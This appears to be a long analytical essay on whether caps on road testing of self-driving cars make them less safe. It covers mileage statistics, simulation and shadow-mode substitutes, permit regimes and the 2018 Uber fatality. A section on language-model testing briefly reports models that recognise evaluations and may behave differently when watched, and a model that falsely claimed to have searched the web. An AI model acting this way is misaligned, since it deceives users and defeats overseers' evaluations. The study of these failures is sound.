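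California's mileage figures are minimums, but a regulator could set similar figures as caps. With a cap of 50,000 miles, a developer could only count on finding faults that occur more than once per 16,700 miles. A cap of 500,000 miles would lower that rate to once per 167,000 miles, and a cap of 10 million would lower it to once per 3.3 million. Raising the cap from 500,000 to 10 million miles therefore helps mainly with faults that occur between once per 167,000 and once per 3.3 million miles. Testing under either cap will probably reveal more common faults and miss much rarer ones.

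Faults in that middle range can matter a great deal. Ten cars that each drive 100 miles a day for six months cover about 180,000 miles, so they have a 17% chance of encountering a fault that occurs once per million miles. If the company then deploys 10,000 such cars, they drive a million miles a day and encounter the fault about once a day. The cap has then delayed the fault's discovery until customers are using the cars, as the critics say it does.

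But a trial far too short to prove anything about deaths can still prevent some, because many dangerous faults appear long before they kill anyone. Suppose a car misreads a certain kind of junction once per 100,000 miles, and one misreading in a thousand kills someone. This fault alone would cause a death every 100 million miles, about the death rate of human driving as a whole. A trial of 500,000 miles would have a 99% chance of revealing the misreading and a 0.5% chance of causing a death, or less with a competent safety driver.

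All of this assumes that engineers recognise the misreading when it happens and that the test miles include the right kind of junction, which half a million miles of motorway driving might not include.

### Proving that fatal crashes are rare

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) calculates how far self-driving cars would have to drive to show that they are safe. Its benchmarks are the US rates for 2013, which were 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles. If a car has probability *R* of completing a mile without a failure, it has probability *R^n* of completing *n* miles without one. To show with confidence *C* that a car is at least that reliable, it must drive *n = ln(1 − C)/ln R* miles without a failure. Showing with 95% confidence that self-driving cars meet the benchmark for deaths would therefore take 275 million miles without a death,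 which is also the answer the rule of three gives. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

Self-driving cars will sometimes fail, so Kalra and Paddock also asked how far a fleet must drive to measure its failure rate to within 20%, and how far it must drive to show that this rate is 20% lower than that of human drivers. A fleet whose failure rate really is 20% lower has an 80% chance of passing the second test (80% power).

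| Purpose of the driving | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match the human rate, with no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Measure the rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Show a 20% improvement | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The 100-car fleet would need about 400 years to drive 8.8 billion miles and about 500 to drive 11 billion. Proving a smaller improvement, such as a 5% reduction in deaths, would take 215 billion miles, or nearly 10,000 years, a figure that Kalra and Paddock call "almost ludicrous".

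Even the figure of 275 million is optimistic, since it assumes that nobody dies. A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would average three deaths over that distance and would have only a 5% chance of having none. A fleet ten times as safe would still have at least one death, and so fail the test, about a quarter of the time.

The human benchmark is also uncertain. People don't report all crashes and injuries, and the US death rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013. Kalra and Paddock treated the benchmark as exactly known but note that accounting for this uncertainty would require even more miles.

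### What a larger permit would prove

These figures give critics of strict limits one good argument. No test fleet can supply statistical proof of a low death rate before release, so requiring that proof amounts to a ban. Kalra (2016) made this point in the RAND commentary on how safe is safe enough. Kalra argued that widespread deployment would be "the true test", because 10,000 cars driving around the clock would cover 275 million miles in six weeks, but that it might never happen if standards were too strict.

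But the figures also weaken the case for larger trials. With 1,000 test cars instead of 100, the fleet could finish the death-free test in 15 months but would still need about 50 years to show a 20% improvement. With 10,000 cars, showing that improvement would take five years, but a programme of that size is effectively a commercial service. A regulator who allows 100 test cars instead of 1,000 therefore makes some faults harder to find but gives up little proof of a lower death rate, because 1,000 cars could hardly provide that proof in time either.

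Some engineers think that assuming a fleet of 100 cars distorts the result. In a mailing-list exchange quoted in Chambers's *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025), the software researcher Derek Jones called the 400-year figure "just silly". He calculated that 100,000 cars driving an hour a day, 250 days a year, would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. Lorenzo Strigini, who studies software reliability at City St George's, University of London, replied that Kalra and Paddock were asking what a company can show before a regulator allows mass operation, and that a test fleet of 100 suits that question. Data from Jones's fleet could show only whether a car already in mass use had been safe. Both calculations are correct, and together they imply that direct proof about deaths will come after release.

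Fleets have grown since 2016, when Google's 55 cars had driven about 1.3 million miles. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, reported 127 million miles without a human driver by September 2025 and nearly 200 million by February 2026. The later total is more than Kalra and Paddock's formula requires to show a 20% improvement in reported injuries or crashes. It is less than a fiftieth of the 11 billion miles and still short of the 275 million death-free miles, although at that pace Waymo would pass the 275 million mark later in 2026. The benchmark also counts every crash death, whoever caused it, so a death would count against Waymo even if a human driver ran into its car.

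Kalra and Paddock recommended pilot studies as a step between testing and widespread use, with rules designed from the start to change as evidence came in. They also wanted developers to supplement road tests with simulation and other methods. But Kalra wrote in RAND's *When Will We Know Self-Driving Cars Are Safe?* (2016) that no simulation or model could prove safety either.

### Easier standards and other evidence

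Brad Templeton (2017), in *No, you don't need to drive a billion miles*, argued that the aim should be to show that a car is unlikely to be *much worse* than a human driver, so a regulator might not need proof that it is better. Like Kalra, Templeton compared the cars to teenage drivers, who get a licence after a basic test and lose it if they do badly. After track tests, simulation and supervised driving, the company would run the cars without safety drivers and record every incident. If incidents were too frequent, it would restrict where the cars drove or bring back the safety drivers until it had fixed the problem.

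Kalra and Paddock had already noted that a test of this kind, which statisticians call a non-inferiority test, could need fewer miles. How many fewer depends on what counts as "much worse". By the rule of three, it takes about 140 million miles without a death to rule out a death rate twice that of human drivers, and 27.5 million to rule out one ten times as high. A small trial can't cover even 27.5 million miles. Templeton's scheme therefore has to rely on common incidents as a warning of rare ones, and on the company being able to withdraw its cars quickly.

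Bishop (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, suggested counting crashes instead of deaths, since driverless cars will still have the seat belts and airbags that keep crashes from killing people. He estimated that a million miles would be enough, which 100 cars could cover in a year at 10,000 miles each. A trial of that size is practical, but the figure again assumes no failures. Google's cars had 11 crashes in their 1.3 million miles, although seven were too minor for an official report. The method also assumes that self-driving cars have the same mix of minor and serious crashes as human drivers. If a car avoids most minor crashes but occasionally fails to detect a pedestrian at high speed, counting crashes would make it look safer than it is.

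Developers also know something about a car before it reaches the road. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) point out in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* that earlier mileage calculations ignored this knowledge. They use a cautious form of Bayesian inference, starting with a degree of confidence based on the design and its checks, then updating it as the cars drive.

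A simplified example shows how much prior beliefs matter. Suppose engineers are 90% sure that a car causes one death per billion miles, but see a 10% chance that a hidden flaw raises the rate to one per 10 million. After 50 million miles without a death, less than a fifth of the distance in Kalra and Paddock's easiest test for deaths, the probability of the flaw falls below 0.1%. After 500,000 miles without a death, it falls only from 10% to 9.6%.

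Strigini, who worked on the 2019 study, and Bev Littlewood reached a similar conclusion about aircraft in 1993. To claim a one-in-a-billion chance of an accident per flying hour, a manufacturer must be almost that confident before test flights begin, because the flights add almost nothing to its confidence. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), which extends the method for cars, also finds a substantial advantage when the design justifies strong expectations of safety before road testing. Driving the few hundred thousand miles allowed by a permit can't create such expectations about deaths, though it can overturn them if a serious fault appears.

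All of these calculations assume that the car stays the same while it accumulates miles. Chambers, a systems engineer, argues that any change to a line of code or to a parameter in a neural network invalidates the safety record so far. Koopman (2025), in a message to the same *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* discussion, says more cautiously that each software update, which may come weekly, could invalidate it, and so could each change in the surroundings. Templeton replies that the old miles keep some value because a new version is very similar to the old one and has been through extensive regression tests, which check that existing features still work. How much value they keep depends on what changed. A new map of one street leaves most of the record intact, while a retrained driving model could alter the car's behaviour anywhere.

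Developers who want to learn from field trials have to change the car's software to fix the problems they find. But the more often they change it, the fewer test miles they have on the version they want to release, which makes it harder to show that this version is safe.

### When each fault is very rare

Philip Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, doubts that companies can make their cars safe by finding and fixing problems, however far they drive. Koopman (2018) compared two imaginary cars for a NASA workshop. Each drives a billion test miles and meets an unsafe surprise once every million miles on average.

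The first car has 100 kinds of surprise, each occurring once per 100 million miles. In a billion miles it encounters each kind about ten times, and with luck the engineers fix them all. The second car has 100,000 kinds, each occurring once per 100 billion miles. In a billion miles it encounters only 1% of them, and fixing those raises the average distance between surprises from 1 million miles to just 1.01 million.

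A billion miles of testing therefore makes the first car much safer but barely improves the second. Whether a limit on testing makes real systems less safe depends on which car they resemble more. A million-mile cap would leave the first car much less safe than it could be, because the engineers would see only about one of its 100 faults. The same cap would make almost no difference to the safety of the second car.

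A short trial can't easily distinguish the two cars, since both meet about one surprise per million miles. The clearest sign is how often the surprises repeat. If engineers fixed nothing for 100 million miles, each car would meet about 100 surprises. More than a third of the first car's surprises would repeat an earlier kind, while almost all of the second car's would be new. A developer who claims that more miles will make its car safer could support the claim by showing how often the failures it now sees resemble earlier ones.

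In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* (2026), Koopman argues that real driving is closer to the second car's case. Many rare situations combine ordinary things in an unusual way. If a pedestrian is resting a hand on the pole of a fixed stop sign, a car should stop, wait for the person to let go and cross, and then go on. But if a construction worker is holding a portable stop sign, the car should wait until the worker turns it round. A company could collect any number of examples of signs, poles and people without collecting that combination. Koopman adds that retraining doesn't always fix a fault, even after engineers have found it.

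Two replies weaken the objection. The first is that a fix may cover more than the case that prompted it. If each fix for the second car also prevented 50 related surprises, a billion miles could remove more than a third of that car's surprises instead of 1%. Koopman accepted in *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) that generalising from road data would help, but warned that rare events might still make a simple cycle of driving, failing and fixing inadequate.

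The other reply is that a car doesn't have to solve every strange situation if it can detect one and request help. Robotaxi companies employ remote assistants to provide that help. Koopman thinks the services need them, but warns that the car may not detect that it needs help, or the assistant may misread the scene, lack the time to act, or make a mistake. Field trials could test for all of these failures. Extra miles would then show developers, among other things, when the car requests help, which may be easier to improve than its response to every possible event.

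### Releasing cars before they are nearly perfect

Kalra and Groves (2017) assumed in *The Enemy of Good* that self-driving cars improve as they are driven. They compared a policy that lets consumers use the cars once they are 10% safer than the average human driver with policies that wait until they are 75% or 90% safer. They tested these policies across 500 possible futures with different rates of adoption and improvement. Over the long term, early release saved more lives in every future, and in some it saved over half a million more. Over the first 15 years, it saved more lives in nearly all of them, according to Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save "hundreds of thousands" of lives* (2017).

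The result makes sense because cars that are already safer than human drivers, and never become less safe, reduce the risk of death on almost every mile they drive in place of a human. Waiting could save more lives only if it made later cars much safer or sped up their adoption enough to make up for the lost years.

RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of the futures. In one, cars that are 10% safer go on sale in 2020, become about 90% safer by 2035, and account for 80% of miles after 40 years, saving 1.1 million lives by 2070. In the other, regulators insist on nearly perfect cars, which go on sale in 2040, reach 80% of miles in only 30 years, and save 580,000 lives by 2070.

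The gap of 520,000 lives arises both because people use the cars earlier and because that use makes the cars improve faster. A rough reconstruction comes close to RAND's totals by assuming that the cars' safety and their share of miles both rise in a straight line, and that 50,000 people a year would die on the roads without the cars. We can then separate the two effects by varying the dates one at a time.

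| Cars go on sale | Cars become 90% safer | Lives saved by 2070 |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 2035 | 1.10 million |
| 2020 | 2040 | 1.07 million |
| 2035 | 2035 | 0.74 million |
| 2040 | 2040 | 0.54 million |

Faster learning saves only about 23,000 extra lives if the cars go on sale in 2020 either way, because few people own one while it is improving. If regulators instead wait for nearly perfect cars in both cases, reaching that standard five years sooner saves about 195,000. By either calculation, most of the difference in lives saved between RAND's two futures comes from earlier use. From 2040 onwards, the cars are equally safe in both. The study therefore supports the claim that delay leads to more deaths, but it doesn't show that strict rules make the eventual car more dangerous.

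The model also does not test whether driving makes the cars safer. Users choose how fast safety improves, and the model calculates the consequences, according to its documentation, *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (Kalra and Groves, 2017). *The Enemy of Good* finds that waiting could do about as well if the cars improved rapidly without widespread deployment, but calls this implausible. That judgement is reasonable if a car resembles Koopman's first example, but much less so if it resembles the second, which would hardly improve with deployment either.

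If the cars are assumed to improve steadily, their initial safety hardly affects how many lives they save. In the same reconstruction, a car that is 50% *more* dangerous than human drivers in 2020 causes about 2,400 extra deaths before it becomes safer than they are in 2025, and still saves about 1.07 million lives by 2070. If the expected improvement never came, the extra deaths would continue and grow as more people bought the car.

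A regulator who adopted the 10% threshold would also have trouble checking whether a car met it. Test cars would have to drive about 51 billion miles to show a 10% reduction in deaths, according to the formula in *Driving to Safety*, which is more than four times the distance needed to show a 20% reduction. RAND acknowledges that there is no accepted method for telling when a car has reached a given level of safety. The regulator would have to rely on evidence from crashes, injuries and engineering, and might approve a car somewhat less safe than it appeared.

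In *How Safe Is Really "Safe Enough" for Autonomous Vehicles?*, Koopman treats a net reduction in harm as only a starting point, because a car could reduce total deaths and still shift risk from one group to another, for instance from its passengers to pedestrians.

RAND disclosed that Kalra's husband was co-founder and president of Nuro, a self-driving vehicle company, and stated that neither he nor the companies he had worked for had influenced the report. The report's conclusion was more cautious than its numbers. Kalra repeated the earlier warning about a public backlash and thought the best threshold was probably between slightly better than the average driver and nearly perfect.

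## Experiments on what can replace real-world testing

Engineers can test systems without field trials by using closed tracks, recordings of ordinary drives, simulators and, for language models, laboratory tests. If these substitutes give the same information as field trials, strict limits on field trials reduce safety only slightly. Critics of strict limits assume that only field trials can supply the data that make a system safe. Researchers have compared several of the substitutes with real use.

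### Making dangerous moments common

Engineers learn nothing about crashes from most miles of driving, because nothing dangerous happens in them. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) built a test that makes dangerous moments more frequent, then corrects the results for that change. They began with simulated traffic in which virtual drivers behave like the people in large sets of recorded driving. They then trained a neural network to pick the moments when a nearby driver should do something hazardous, such as cutting in front of the car under test. The rest of the time, the virtual drivers behaved normally.

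Statisticians call the correction importance sampling. Suppose a driver cuts in at a certain moment once in 10,000 times in normal traffic, but once in 10 in the test. Each resulting crash then counts as a thousandth of a crash. In general, if a stretch of driving *x* has probability *P(x)* in normal traffic and *q(x)* in the test, a crash in it has the weight *P(x)/q(x)*. On average, the weighted crashes give the normal crash rate, provided the test can produce every crash that normal traffic can.

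On a simulated two-lane highway, the car crashed in about 3 of every 1,000 test runs, compared with 1.6 in 10 million in normal simulated traffic. Estimating the crash rate to within 30% took about 91,000 test runs, compared with 190 million runs in normal traffic. Feng and colleagues then put a real Lincoln on two closed tracks and surrounded it with virtual traffic. Reaching the same precision took 156 runs on one track and 117 on the other, compared with more than 20 million in normal traffic, over 100,000 times as many.

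That figure does not by itself remove the need for the centuries of driving that Kalra and Paddock calculated, because the "normal traffic" in the comparison is also simulated. The method quickly finds how often the car would crash in that simulation, and the result applies to real roads only if the simulated drivers behave like real ones. If the traffic model gives a manoeuvre a probability of zero, the estimate leaves out the crashes it causes. Feng and colleagues also note that they mainly covered moving objects and road geometry, two of the six layers that engineers use to describe a driving scene. Weather, road signs and temporary roadworks belong to other layers, so Koopman's construction worker with a portable stop sign would not appear.

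The tracks did add real tyres, brakes and steering, and a closed track is the best place to learn about these. Engineers can also stage a near-collision there with dummies instead of people. The main drawback is that track tests are slow. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) explains that Waymo could not feasibly run a large number of them for every software release, so it also uses simulation.

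Mixing simulation with real-world testing helps to some extent. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, 2025) compared two kinds of driving software in pure simulation, two mixtures of real and virtual elements, and fully real tests. Mixed reality gave the software more realistic sensor data without making the tests less safe. But the vehicle was a small model driving indoors, so the result may not apply to a full-sized car in traffic.

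### Replaying crashes and ordinary drives

Because fatal crashes are rare, Waymo also tested its software in simulations of fatal crashes that human drivers had already had. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2021), in *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes*, used police reports to reconstruct how vehicles had moved in fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, from 2008 to 2017. They then replaced one human driver at a time with Waymo's software, running 91 simulations of 72 crashes.

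In 52 simulations, the software took the place of the driver who had started the crash, and it avoided the crash every time. Waymo's *Replaying real life* (2021) attributes this to driving consistently and obeying traffic rules, such as speed limits and red lights. In the other 39, the software had to respond to someone else's mistake. It avoided 82% of those crashes and made another 10% less severe. In the remaining 8%, another vehicle hit the simulated car from behind.

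No test fleet of the time could have gathered this evidence on the road. Waymo's cars had driven 6.1 million miles in 2019 without a severe collision, so their record contained almost nothing about fatal situations. But Waymo chose the crashes because a human had failed in them. The software's own fatal errors are likely to have different causes, such as misreading an unusual object rather than driving drunk. Scanlon and colleagues acknowledge that human crashes may not represent those that a widely deployed system would have. They also ran each simulation only once, without modelling the uncertainty in the reconstruction or in the software's performance. The study shows that the software can avoid many familiar human errors, but it doesn't establish which new errors the software makes.

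Recordings of ordinary drives are far more plentiful. In the simplest kind of replay, engineers feed recorded camera and sensor data to a new version of the software and compare its plan with what the human driver did. This lets them check whether the software detects a cyclist, without putting a cyclist at risk. But the recording doesn't change in response to the software's decisions. If the software would have moved left, the next image still shows the road from the human driver's position.

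Engineers call this open-loop testing. In a closed-loop test, the scene changes after each decision, so small errors can build up into a crash. *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2025) finds that common open-loop scores, such as the average distance between the planned path and the recorded one, have almost no correlation with closed-loop results. This makes sense, because software can stay close to the human's path for an hour and still make a dangerous mistake at one junction. Scores from the paper's own method, which adds synthetic views to the recordings, correlate strongly with the closed-loop results, although those results come from a simulator rather than real roads.

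Better scoring of offline tests may also help replace real-world testing. *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (2025) compared offline scores with real drives and found that scores that weighted errors by the software's uncertainty best predicted whether a drive would succeed.

### Shadow mode

Shadow mode makes the same comparison live, while a human drives the car. The software's mistakes endanger nobody, because it controls nothing.

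This gives developers data on situations that nobody thought to include in track tests or simulations. A large fleet of ordinary cars will eventually pass a worker holding a portable stop sign, and engineers can see how the software interpreted the scene. A permit that limits the number of self-driving test cars doesn't limit the data collected from ordinary cars.

But shadow mode can't show what would have happened if the car had followed the software when it disagreed with the human. Waymo had a similar problem whenever a safety driver took over from the software. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) describes how engineers start a simulation with the car's position and speed just before the takeover, let the software continue, and check whether the car's path would have crossed the recorded positions of other road users. Those road users would sometimes have reacted to the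 car, so the engineers must also model their behaviour. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) calls this modelling an active area of research.

The human driver also keeps the car out of trouble that the software would have got into. Suppose the software tends to drift slowly towards the kerb. In shadow mode the car never reaches the kerb, because the human stays in the middle of the lane. Engineers see only small disagreements between the software's steering and the human's, and don't learn whether the software can recover from its own mistakes.

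### How well simulation predicts the road

*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026), a review of 235 studies, describes two ways a simulated test can mislead. If a car passes in simulation but fails on the road, the test gives false confidence, which can lead to the release of an unsafe car. If the car fails only in simulation, the test gives a false alarm, which wastes engineers' time. *Cam2Sim* (2026) reports a small example of a false alarm. A real car completed all three runs of a route, but the same software failed all three in an ordinary simulator. When the researchers made the simulated images more realistic, the software completed all three.

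The 235 studies provide limited evidence of how often each kind of disagreement between simulated and real tests occurs. Only 61 report measurements from more than one of four broad groups (sensor data, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes), and only three cover all four. More realistic images may not change how a car drives, and a small timing error can change whether it brakes in time. Lambertenghi and colleagues therefore call for sets of matched simulated and real tests that count both kinds of disagreement.

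Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, used matched tests to calculate how many real drives a simulator can save. They paired each real drive with a simulated reconstruction of the same drive and measured, for example, how close the car came to another vehicle. If the two measurements agree, a large number of extra simulated drives can sharpen the estimate from a few real ones. With *n* paired drives and *k* extra simulated ones, the variance of the estimate falls by the fraction

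*ρ² · k / (k + n)*,

where *ρ* is the correlation between simulated and real results. Even with unlimited simulation, a correlation of 0.9 cuts the variance by 81%, which makes each real drive worth about five.

At intersections, the correlation between the simulated and real closest distances was 0.995, and 138 real drives plus 781 simulated ones gave as precise an estimate as 807 real drives alone. For a four-legged robot, the correlation between simulated and real errors in following speed commands was only 0.07, so simulation barely reduced the number of real tests needed. Training a correction on 50 of the 200 real tests raised the correlation to 0.62, which reduced the number of real tests needed to about 145.

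The driving result is impressive but narrow. The simulator reconstructed drives that the same software had already made, so the study doesn't show how well the simulator would predict how a new version drives in a new city. The result also concerns averages, and a simulator could predict the usual gap between two cars almost perfectly but still be wrong about the one drive in a million that ends in a death. Luo and colleagues say engineers must examine such extremes separately.

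### Simulators that learn from video

Since about 2023, engineers have increasingly used *world models*, which are neural networks that learn from video to predict what a car's cameras will show next. As *ZYT-World* (2026) describes, the driving software plans a movement based on the generated images, the world model generates the images that should follow, and the software plans again. Engineers don't have to build the virtual streets by hand, and they can repeat a dangerous scene as often as they like.

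Some of these models now imitate real images very closely. *Beyond the Benchmark* (2026) gave driving software both real images and generated versions of them. The software made the same decision to go or stop for 99.0% of images, and its planned positions four seconds ahead typically differed by 15 centimetres. But the other road users in the simulation followed their recorded paths whatever the tested car did. The simulation can therefore show crashes that a real driver would have braked to avoid, and miss cases where the car would have made a real driver swerve.

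Engineers can also use a world model to rank control programs before trying them in the real world. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) describes two such systems for robots, which their developers checked by comparing the simulated rankings with real-world ones. It warns that how closely the rankings agree depends on which programs the developers compare. A simulator tuned on familiar programs may misrank a new one that gets into unfamiliar situations or exploits a flaw in the simulator.

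*Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict* (Oefinger, Schäfer and colleagues, 2026) explains why a world model, a simulator trained on recorded driving, may be unreliable in safety tests. The recorded drivers mostly drove sensibly, so the training data contains thousands of examples of cars slowing down for a red light and hardly any of cars driving onto the pavement. The model therefore has to extrapolate to predict what follows an unusual action, which is the kind of action a safety test most needs to judge. In a comparison of two driving world models, the one with the better-looking video was worse at following the actions it was given. The paper proposes that a simulator's results should count as safety evidence only within a declared range of conditions, and only after they have matched real-world results in that range.

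Training data can cover driving situations unevenly. The model in *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) learned from 5.4 million samples of driving, but only 12,000 came from the public sources that supplied clips of events such as collisions. A model trained in one city or one kind of weather may also fail in others, according to *Latent World Models for Automated Driving* (2026).

### Laboratory tests of language models

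A developer can send a language model millions of messages in a laboratory without endangering anyone. The hard part is choosing messages that resemble real use. Many safety tests consist of a fixed list of dangerous requests that the model should refuse, and the score can depend on trivial details. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues (2025) reworded the instructions around each of 160 such requests in 20 ways and tested 11 models on them. For most models, the safety score varied by at least 5% between wordings, and for one by 20%. In some cases, capitalizing a few letters turned a refusal into an answer.

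Stanovsky and colleagues contrast this with car crash tests. Engineers expect a car that withstands a crash at 100 km/h to withstand one at a lower speed, because they understand the physics, but no comparable theory connects one wording of a request with another. They tested fairly small models and didn't measure behaviour after release, so their results show that these scores are fragile, but not how far they are from behaviour in real use.

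Models may also recognise that they are being tested and change their behaviour. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) points out that this can bias results in either direction. A model may behave well because it detects a test, or badly because it detects that its actions have no real consequences.

Developers can't rely on a model to say when it suspects a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that, for each of six models, a simple classifier could tell test prompts from real conversations using only the model's internal activity. Yet more than 93.9% of each model's sampled answers gave no sign that it had noticed a test. The classifier may have relied partly on differences in how the two sets of prompts were written, rather than on a belief about being tested. Even so, the finding weakens checks such as the one in *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which compares how often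 a model mentions being tested in safety evaluations and in real use. Similar rates are reassuring, but the model could still be recognizing tests without mentioning it.

OpenAI has tried to build pre-release tests from real conversations. For *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took past ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, cut each one off after a user's message, and had a new model write the next reply. Other models then counted the replies that showed any of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and the researchers used this count as a prediction. After release, they made the same count in real conversations and compared it with the prediction. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases.

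The replayed conversations looked much more like real use than standard tests did. When the researchers asked a model to sort conversations into tests and real use, it labelled at least 98.9% of standard tests as tests, but only 5.38% of real conversations and a similar share of replayed ones.

When the frequency of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method predicted the direction correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54% for OpenAI's older tests on the same categories. Across all 20 categories, however, its forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no more accurate than assuming no change from the previous model. Its worst error was in predicting how often a model would use the web browser as a calculator while pretending to have searched the web. It predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues trace most of this error to differences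 between their test software and the live product. Engineers may be able to remove these differences.

Models that act on other computer systems, such as by editing files or sending messages, are harder to test this way. They need something to act on, but giving an unreleased model access to live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues had a second model imitate the real tools' responses, using copies of the code and records of earlier tool use. A third model, asked to pick the real version from a pair, chose the imitation 49.5% of the time, about what guessing would produce.

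Replaying old conversations can still miss rare failures. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a million replayed ones. Old conversations also don't include dangerous tasks that nobody yet gives to models. Evaluators can invent such tasks, but *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, notes that a model could reasonably suspect a test because the stakes are so high.

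### What still has to come from the field

Developers can therefore learn a lot without putting the public at extra risk. They can measure braking on a track, use recordings to check whether the software detects pedestrians, simulate known kinds of crashes, and use shadow mode to find situations they had not imagined. A developer who says that only a larger field trial could reveal these kinds of faults is probably wrong.

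Engineers can't learn in advance how people will respond to a new system. If pedestrians grow careless around driverless cars, as Kalra speculated, no recording made before the cars arrived will contain that behaviour. Records of earlier language models likewise won't contain the uses people invent for an ability those models lacked. Engineers can program a guess about such responses into a simulator, but they need real encounters to find out whether the guess is right.

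Every good simulator in these experiments also depended on field data. Feng and colleagues built their traffic from recorded driving, Luo and colleagues needed real drives to measure the correlation, and OpenAI needed conversations from earlier releases. Simulators therefore reproduce recorded situations better than unrecorded ones. Engineers can simulate new combinations of familiar elements, such as a pedestrian, a stop sign and fog, but someone has to think of the combination or a program has to search for it.

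This dependence justifies smaller field trials than critics often ask for. Most driving recordings come from cars with human drivers, which need no special permit, and validating a simulator can take only hundreds of matched drives, with a safety driver on board. A good simulator makes a cap on test miles less of a problem for measuring ordinary performance. It helps much less when a permit excludes certain places or conditions. If a car may not drive in snow, its developer can simulate snow but can't check whether the simulation is accurate.

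Language models have a similar problem at first release, because a new developer has no past conversations to replay. Public collections can partly fill this gap. When Williams and colleagues used WildChat, a public set of conversations from 2023 and 2024, their predictions were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 when they used OpenAI's own recent data. A small monitored release would let a new developer start collecting its own conversations, whereas a ban on all early use would leave it with only the less accurate public data.

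## What self-driving cars revealed on public roads under different rules

Developers have tested self-driving cars on public roads under strict permits and under almost no rules. If strict permits make the eventual vehicle less safe, the test results should show some sign of it. But companies choose where to test, so a state's results also reflect its roads, its weather and the companies it attracts.

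### Permits outside California

Arizona has no equivalent of California's three stages. Under a 2021 law, a company can run driverless cars once it has certified that they obey traffic law and can bring themselves to a safe stop, and has told the police how to deal with them. Texas required even less until 2025, when a new law made companies get state authorisation before offering a commercial driverless service. Companies in every state must report certain crashes to NHTSA.

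China largely leaves permits to its cities, which usually let a company move the supervisor from the driver's seat to the passenger seat and then to a remote centre. Britain allows trials with a safety driver under existing law and is phasing in separate rules for driverless cars. In the European Union, each country authorises its own trials, while common rules govern the approval of vehicles for sale. New York is among the most restrictive American states.

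| Place | Supervision | Scale | Data | Latest position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arizona | None in the car, once the company has certified it | No cap | Federal crash reports | Waymo still serves Phoenix streets but paused freeway rides in November 2026 |
| Texas | None in the car, but commercial driverless service needs state authorisation | No cap | Federal crash reports, and a recorder in the car | Waymo still serves Austin streets but paused freeway rides in November 2026 |
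| Chinese cities | In the driver's seat at first, later in the passenger seat or remote | Each permit names the vehicles and zones | Crash reports and driving data to the city | Paid driverless services in several cities by 2025, including Wuhan and Beijing |
| United Kingdom | A safety driver, in the car or remote, for ordinary trials | No national cap on ordinary trials | A recorder in the car, with data for investigators | Full regime for driverless cars due in the second half of 2027 |
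| European Union | Each country decides | Up to 1,500 cars of one type a year under the approval rules of 2022 | Manufacturers report serious incidents | Countries may also allow trials under the AI Act since August 2026 |
| New York | A person at the wheel | Eight Waymo cars under New York City's first permit, in August 2025 | Regular reports to the city | In February 2026 the governor withdrew a plan for driverless services outside New York City |

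New York's limit prevents a lot of test driving. Eight cars that each cover 100 miles a day drive about 290,000 miles a year, which gives them a 25% chance of encountering a fault that occurs once per million miles. Waymo can make up some of those miles in San Francisco, which also has dense traffic, but it won't learn much there about driving through Manhattan in a snowstorm. Under the far looser European limit, 1,500 cars driving the same daily distance would cover about 55 million miles a year, so engineers could count on encountering any fault that occurs more than once per 18 million miles.

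### Uber's move to Arizona

On 14 December 2016 Uber began carrying passengers in San Francisco in self-driving Volvos, each with an employee at the wheel. It had not applied for California's testing permit. The permit cost $150, and twenty other companies already held one. Uber argued that its cars needed constant human supervision and so weren't autonomous in the legal sense. The same day, the state DMV ordered it to stop. One of the cars had driven through a red light that morning. Uber blamed the employee, but *The New York Times* later reported, based on internal documents, that the software had failed to recognise the light.

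A week later the DMV revoked the registrations of Uber's 16 cars. Uber trucked the cars to Arizona, whose governor, Doug Ducey, had publicly welcomed the company. Uber then applied for the California permit after all and received it in March 2017, so it could test in both states for the following year.

On the night of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving Volvos killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. She was the first pedestrian killed by a self-driving test car. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates major transport accidents, published its findings in November 2019.

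The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, which was enough time to stop. But the software classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded her earlier positions and predicted her path from scratch, so it repeatedly failed to detect that she was moving into the car's lane. It was not designed to account for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk.

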